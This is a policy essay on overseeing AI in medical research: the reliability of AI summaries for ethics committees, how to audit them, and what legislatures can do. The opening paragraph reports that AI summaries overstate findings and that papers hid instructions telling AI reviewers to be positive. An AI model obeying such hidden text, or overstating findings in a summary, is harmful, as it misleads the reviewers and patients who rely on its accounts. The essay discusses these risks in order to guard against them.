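AI summaries can mislead by overstating findings. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared almost 5,000 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. The odds of generalising too broadly were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for summaries written by people. Asking the models to be accurate made overgeneralisation more common. "The drug was well tolerated in 54 patients over 12 weeks" can easily become "the drug is well tolerated", and a busy committee member has no reason to doubt it. Some authors have also tried to influence AI reviewers directly. In July 2025, Nikkei found 17 research papers with instructions to be positive hidden in white or tiny text. Hidden text is easy to remove before a model reads a document, but someone has to think of doing so.

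Reviewers may also stop reading submissions and leave the work to AI. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. The company benefits from a high estimate, but even half that share would mean thousands of reviews. NIH forbids its reviewers to use AI for their critiques but can't easily check whether they do. Doctors have readily accepted wrong answers from machines despite their training, and a committee member with 80 protocols to review has more reason than most people to do the same.

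A committee can make it harder for reviewers to rely too heavily on AI summaries, with little extra work. Each reviewer could write down the two or three most serious risks from the protocol itself before opening the AI summary. The chair could occasionally include a protocol whose summary leaves out a known harm, and count how many reviewers notice the omission.

### Auditing the summaries

Planted errors test the reviewers, but testing the software requires someone to compare its summaries with the full documents. The number of comparisons matters greatly.

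Suppose 2% of an AI tool's summaries omit a serious harm. A committee that checks 50 summaries at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one omission, so it has more than one chance in three of finding nothing wrong. For a 95% chance, it would need to check 149, since the probability that none of them omits a serious harm is 0.98 to the power 149, or just under 5%.

Human checkers miss omissions too. If they notice only 80% of them, the rate they can detect falls from 2% to 1.6%, and the sample has to grow to 186. The checker should read the full protocol and list its harms before seeing the summary, because someone who reads the summary first will tend to look for the harms it mentions.

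Even if a check of 149 summaries finds no omissions, the true omission rate could still be about 2%, by the same arithmetic that applies to side effects in a drug trial. The committee in the example receives 960 protocols a year, so its members could receive up to about 19 summaries a year that leave out a serious harm.

At six hours each, 149 full readings would take 894 hours, nearly four months of that committee's total capacity. No committee that is already behind will do it. Ten committees using the same tool could split the job, each reading 15 protocols in 90 hours. The sample should include extra protocols from the riskiest trials, where an omission would do the most damage.

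The audit also has to be repeated whenever the software changes substantially. In 11 months, Elsa went from version 1.0 to 4.0, and the FDA replaced its underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. An audit of the first version would be little evidence of how well the fourth performs. A regulator or committee that relies on summaries should therefore keep a set of protocols that people have read in full, with the harms listed, and test each new version on them before anyone uses it. It should keep the set private so that no developer can train a model on the answers.

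## What legislatures can change

A regulator can test its software and reorganise its staff, but it needs a legislature to give it new legal powers or a bigger budget. Legislatures also decide which research needs permission, who gives it and what happens to people who ignore the rules, though they rarely examine individual trials.

### Five tools

| Tool | What a legislature can do that a regulator can't | Weakness |
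|---|---|---|
| Duties and agencies | Bring research that no law covers under somebody's authority | Usually takes years |
| Money | Pay for inspectors and attach conditions to public funds | The executive may not spend it as intended |
| Evidence | Make the regulator itself hand over documents and testify | The majority decides whom to question |
| Audits | Order an outside check on whether a whole system works | Auditors can only recommend |
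| Review and repeal | Change or end the regulator's powers | Easy to postpone |

The rofecoxib case shows why new duties matter. The FDA had to bargain with Merck over a warning because no law let it order one, and only Congress could give it that power. A duty in a statute also lasts longer than one in an executive policy, because a president can't repeal a statute by issuing a new memorandum. In 2024 a White House memorandum told federal agencies to notify people affected by their AI systems and to let them opt out. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) points out that its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements.

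Congress has regular influence over the FDA through its funding. A Senate bill for 2027 would provide $3.53 billion in discretionary funding out of a total budget of about $7.38 billion, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Fees from the companies the FDA regulates would supply the rest, about 52%. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the current law expires at the end of September 2027. Because Congress can hardly let the fees lapse, members often attach other reforms to the renewal. For example, the 2007 renewal gave the FDA the power to order warnings.

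But money that Congress approves is not always spent. In September 2026 the White House announced that it would cancel funding Congress had approved, much of it for health programmes. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's appropriations committee, called this a violation of the law, according to an earlier briefing from Holland & Knight (2026).

A regulator can demand records from a drug company, and a legislature can also demand them from the regulator, as the US House did over aducanumab. In the US, the majority party controls this power. Democrats on the health committees began sending letters requesting information in November 2026. From January they will chair the committees and be able to issue legally binding subpoenas.

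### Tuskegee and the National Research Act

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, along with about 200 men without it. The doctors wanted to see what the disease did if nobody treated it. They told the men they had "bad blood" and offered them meals, check-ups and money for their burials. By the late 1940s penicillin was the standard cure, but the researchers kept it from them.

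The researchers published about a dozen papers on the study, which other doctors could read. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, complained in 1966 and again in 1968. The government then convened a panel, mostly of doctors, which decided in 1969 that the study should continue. Buxtun eventually gave his documents to a journalist. Jean Heller of the Associated Press broke the story on July 25, 1972, and the government ended the study that autumn.

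Senator Edward Kennedy opened hearings on human experimentation in February 1973. Two survivors of the Tuskegee study, Charles Pollard and Lester Scott, told the senators they had believed the doctors were treating them. The hearings also covered research on prisoners and the use of unapproved contraceptives on poor women, which made it harder to dismiss Tuskegee as a single lapse.

Kennedy wanted a permanent national board with the power to regulate all such research. The House wouldn't support it, so he settled for a temporary commission that could only advise, on condition that the health department issued its own rules. President Nixon signed the National Research Act on July 12, 1974, just under two years after Heller's article.

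The Act required institutions that applied for federal health research funding to have a review board. At most five of the commission's 11 members could be researchers who had worked with human subjects. Congress also required the health secretary to publish each of the commission's recommendations and then, within 180 days, either act on it or give reasons for refusing. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 set out the principles that still guide US ethics review.

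The compromise left a gap that still exists. Congress tied the requirement for ethics review to federal money, and the FDA later extended it to research on products it regulates. A company that uses its own money to study people, and isn't developing such a product, may need no ethics review under federal law.

### Warnock and the licensing of embryo research

Britain acted in response to a breakthrough rather than a scandal. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in July 1978. IVF allowed researchers to study embryos outside the body, but no law regulated this research. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. Her 16-member committee included doctors, lawyers and a theologian.

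In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority that scientists would not control, and a ban on keeping any embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The first trace of the spine appears at about that point, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock accepted that people would never agree on when life begins to matter, and wanted a limit that everyone could understand and an inspector could check. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

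In February 1985 the MP Enoch Powell's bill to ban research on human embryos won its first main vote in the British Parliament by 238 to 66, and only delaying tactics by its opponents stopped it. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected clinics and laboratories while politicians argued. Scientists and patients used the time to explain what the research was for. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, a London team reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos to avoid inherited diseases that mainly affect boys. MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research.

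The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work in August 1991. Nobody may do research on a human embryo without its licence, whoever funds the work, and keeping an embryo past the limit can lead to ten years in prison. The chair, the deputy chair and at least half the members must be neither doctors nor scientists involved in embryo research or fertility treatment.

### Acting before or after a scandal

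Congress acted within two years of the Tuskegee exposure, but 42 years after the study began. Parliament set its limit on embryo research 12 years after Louise Brown's birth, long before anyone could break it, since researchers did not keep embryos alive for as long as 13 days until 2016. Parliament also covered private laboratories, which Congress did not, perhaps because Parliament was designing a system for a whole field instead of responding to one government study.

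Rules made in advance can also be wrong. If Powell's bill had passed in 1985, the work that led to the embryo tests would have been a crime. Fixed limits become outdated, too. The authority has backed an extension to 28 days, and its law does not clearly cover embryo-like structures grown from stem cells, which nobody could make in 1990. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*, but the state replaced it in May 2026.

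The two approaches work best together. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating drug companies, and his bill was in trouble, when the thalidomide disaster became front-page news in July 1962. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The bill's text was largely ready, and the scandal supplied the votes for Congress to pass a version of it that October. Since then, companies have had to prove that their drugs work.

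A legislature that acts only after a scandal will not deal with some failures of AI-driven research. If software wrongly rejected a good compound, for example, no identifiable victims could testify.

### The US Congress at the end of 2026

Members of Congress worry about privacy as AI enters clinical trials and drug development, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The article also quotes Senator Tammy Baldwin's view that Congress has barely begun to protect patients. But most of the bills concern AI in patient care rather than research.

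In February the Senate health committee, then chaired by the Republican Bill Cassidy, published *Patients and Families First*, a report on modernising the FDA that covers AI, evidence from ordinary care and digital tools in trials. Cassidy complained that "unnecessary bottlenecks" keep products from patients, according to the College of American Pathologists' *FDA modernization proposals target AI, digital tools*. Such reports have no legal force, but they often show what the committee's chair will put in a bill.

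At a hearing in March, senators asked whether people who upload health data to AI tools need more protection. Senator Cassidy thought they needed some safeguards, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers raise questions about security of health data shared with AI tools* (2026). His committee later unanimously approved the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026), which would extend privacy rules to health data that HIPAA doesn't cover.

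On October 29 Cassidy released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, with comments due by December 1. ExecutiveGov (2026) describes its main provisions. The draft would:

- divide AI health products between the FDA and the office that oversees health records technology, with stricter scrutiny for riskier tools
- let the FDA assess changes to software on a rolling basis
- create a way for public programmes to pay for AI tools
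- tell the health department to use more AI itself and to issue guidance on privacy and security

ExecutiveGov's account does not cover how companies use AI to choose drug targets, how they test models that produce evidence for the FDA, or how ethics committees should review AI studies. Section 106(c) does deal directly with research. It would limit the federal research datasets created under it to information that is already public, according to Stand for Health Freedom (2026), a campaign group that opposes medical mandates. This would keep private medical records out, but it would also make the datasets much less useful for medicine. It would not remove the privacy risk, because someone could still identify a person by combining several public datasets. The group wants safeguards against this.

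Stand for Health Freedom also wants separate written consent before anyone uses a patient's data for AI training or for research unrelated to that patient's care. That would give patients control over these uses, but it would limit researchers to the records of patients who agreed, unless Congress wrote broad exceptions. An opt-out that covers every secondary use would be a better compromise.

The draft won't become law in this Congress. Unfinished bills expire in early January, when Democrats take over both chambers and Cassidy gives up the chair. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so a new version would need at least four Republican votes, and President Trump could still veto it. Parts of Cassidy's draft could survive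 because they aren't especially partisan. The renewal of the FDA's fees would be an obvious place for them.

Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell proposes that the most advanced AI models should pass an independent audit before release. According to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), she also wants people to be able to challenge important decisions made with AI and have a qualified person review them. An audit of a general model could help a drug company that builds on it, but it wouldn't show whether the model works for the company's own task.

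### Thirty states and almost no research law

State legislatures have been busier. Legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI-related measures in 2026, according to a count by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, reported by KFF. Governors had signed 108 of them by mid-October. Eight states limited insurers' ability to deny coverage based on AI alone, at least five restricted AI in mental health care, and California required health facilities to protect clinicians' independent judgement when they use AI.

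All of KFF's health examples concern care or insurance, which is understandable because voters deal with insurers and chatbots far more often than with drug-discovery software. The California law might help a doctor who disagrees with software during a hospital trial, but that isn't its main purpose.

States can regulate research. In 2002 Maryland closed much of the gap that the National Research Act had left by applying the federal rules on human subjects research to all such research in the state, whoever funds it. It also required review boards to show their minutes to people who ask. But the federal definition of human subjects can still leave out a project that trains a model on de-identified records. A state that wanted to cover such projects could copy Maryland's law and add a short review for large generative models.

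Federal law could override state rules on clinical AI. In November the agency that runs Medicare published a plan that favours one national standard over separate state rules, though the plan isn't binding, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). KFF thinks a broad override has become less likely under a Democratic Congress.

### Britain and the EU

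Two UK select committees, groups of members of Parliament who examine a department or a subject, have urged the government to end Palantir's contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform. A group led by the US software company won the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, in November 2023. The platform brings together data from separate hospital systems for care and planning, and NHS England has said it isn't for research. But patients who distrust the platform might also opt out of research, since both use NHS records.

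Select committees can question ministers and companies in public, which is especially useful when much of a contract is redacted. NHS England first published this contract with about 70% of its pages blacked out. Committees can't cancel a contract, though. The government should normally respond to a committee within two months, but it can reject every recommendation. Parliament as a whole could change the law, but a government with a majority can usually prevent that.

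The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025, and the European Parliament and member states must agree on it before it becomes law. It would make DNA suppliers screen their orders, cut the maximum standard approval time for a multinational trial from 106 days to 75, and have the EMA write guidance on AI in the development of medicines. The shorter limit would help patients if regulators spend much of the 106 days waiting, but if they spend that time reading applications, they would have 29% less time for the same work, and ethics committees would need more reviewers to keep up.

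In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the duties for high-risk AI would no longer apply directly. In 2026 the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone those duties until August 2028 for AI in products such as devices. Manufacturers argue that without the move they would have to satisfy two overlapping laws, which is a reasonable complaint. But patients would lose the protection of the Act's specific requirements on training data and human oversight unless the Commission wrote equivalents into the device rules. Neither proposal would bring drug-discovery software under the AI Act, which excludes tools made solely for research.

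### Five questions for a bill

A bill can mention oversight throughout without giving anyone a power they can use. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. In North Carolina, for example, a state framework requires agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but expressly creates no enforceable right, so a person whom an agency fails to notify has no recourse. Five questions can help readers find this kind of problem in a bill on AI research.

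1. Who must disclose what, to whom and by when?
2. Who can stop the work, and does the power apply before the harm happens?
3. Who can complain, and who has to answer?
4. Who pays for enforcement?
5. When will somebody review the law, and what must happen then?

This is how the draft PATIENT AI Act does on each question, based on accounts from ExecutiveGov and Stand for Health Freedom, with a possible amendment for each.

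| Question | The draft | A clause that would cover research |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No duty on drug developers mentioned | Sponsors keep a dated log of AI work behind any drug they test on people, and show it to the FDA or an ethics committee on request |
| Stopping work | Sorts products between two agencies | Nobody updates a model during a trial unless the approved plan allows it |
| Complaints | Section 102 sets up discussions on liability | A trial participant can complain to a named office, which must reply within 60 days |
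| Paying for enforcement | Pays for the use of AI tools; no enforcement budget mentioned | Part of the FDA's fees goes to audits of AI evidence |
| Review | None mentioned | An independent audit after three years, and a public reply within 180 days |

The second clause matters because of the draft's rolling reviews. Quick approval of better software makes sense for a product that hospitals already use, but an update during a trial can make the result hard to interpret.

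Enforcement needn't cost much. Suppose the FDA receives 400 submissions a year that rely on AI, audits 20 of them at random and spends 200 hours on each. That is 4,000 hours, or a year's work for two and a half people. At $300,000 per person, including overheads, the audits would cost $750,000 a year, or $1,875 for each submission received. A company already pays more than $4 million in fees to file one new drug application with clinical data. But a company with one bad submission would have a 5% chance of having it audited, and a company with ten would have a 40% chance of having at least one audited. The FDA should therefore audit high-risk models more often, and the penalty for hiding a problem should be large.

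Putting a duty into law does not ensure that agencies carry it out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that checked public records for evidence that agencies had carried out 45 federal AI requirements, and found it for fewer than 40% of them.

Other bills do better on some of the questions, though not for medical research. The draft Great American AI Act would make the largest AI developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours for the most serious. National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026) adds that the act provides for outside auditors, fines and whistleblower protection. The act would apply to companies that build the most advanced models, so a drug company that only uses one would not have to report. U.S. Senator Ed Markey's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would protect health professionals who overrule AI, and has sections on enforcement and whistleblowers. Similar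 protection for laboratory and trial staff would be valuable, because an employee exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study.

### Arguments against new laws

AI changes faster than legislatures can act, so a statute that named particular models or techniques would probably be out of date before it took effect. But the duties in the table don't depend on the technology. A log of what software did, for example, is useful whatever the software is. Congress can put the duties in the statute and leave technical details to the FDA, which can update them more easily. Britain's voluntary licensing of embryo research shows that a temporary body can provide some oversight while legislators debate a law.

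Few legislators understand machine learning, and Congress made this worse in 1995 when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science for more than 20 years. Congress could reopen the office for a tiny fraction of the FDA's budget. But expertise matters less than specialists tend to think. Medical experts made up most of the panel that let the Tuskegee study continue in 1969, and a philosopher led the inquiry that produced Britain's embryo law. Legislators need experts to tell them what is possible and how likely it is to go wrong, but they can decide for themselves whether people should be told what a study is for.

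Lobbying is a harder problem to answer, because the drug and health products industry spends more than $350 million a year lobbying the US government, more than any other industry, and patients can't match that. Leaving the rules to regulators doesn't avoid the problem, since companies lobby them too and pay much of the FDA's budget. Legislatures at least vote in public. They can also limit industry's influence over the bodies they create, as Congress did when it capped the number of researchers on the 1974 commission. Patients would benefit most from duties simple enough for a journalist to check, because lobbyists are most effective at shaping complicated exemptions.

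Companies also warn that strict rules will drive research abroad. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA that overly strict or overly loose rules for medical AI could make the US lose its lead. The risk is real for early trials, because sponsors already go to Australia and China to start them sooner. It is much smaller for conditions attached to approval. A company that wants to sell a drug to Americans has to satisfy the FDA wherever it did the research, so it could not avoid a duty to keep a log by moving the research abroad.

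Clear rules can attract scientists. In 2001, while President George W. Bush was deciding whether to fund research on embryonic stem cells, the biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge, England, where the research was strictly regulated but had public support. One scientist's move is only weak evidence against the warning that strict rules drive scientists away.

The most serious objection is that politicians may use oversight to suppress findings they dislike. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control and took $2.6 million from its budget, the amount the agency had spent on firearm research the year before. The wording didn't ban firearm research, but officials became so cautious that federal funding for it almost disappeared for two decades.

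A legislature is entitled to set moral limits, such as the 14-day rule, and to decide what participants must be told. It should not decide which hypotheses scientists may test or what a regulator concludes about a particular drug. A law can help keep these two kinds of decision separate by giving members of a licensing body fixed terms and requiring any minister who overrules them to publish the reasons. The same protection would be useful against presidents and health secretaries, who have lately put more immediate political pressure on the FDA than Congress has.
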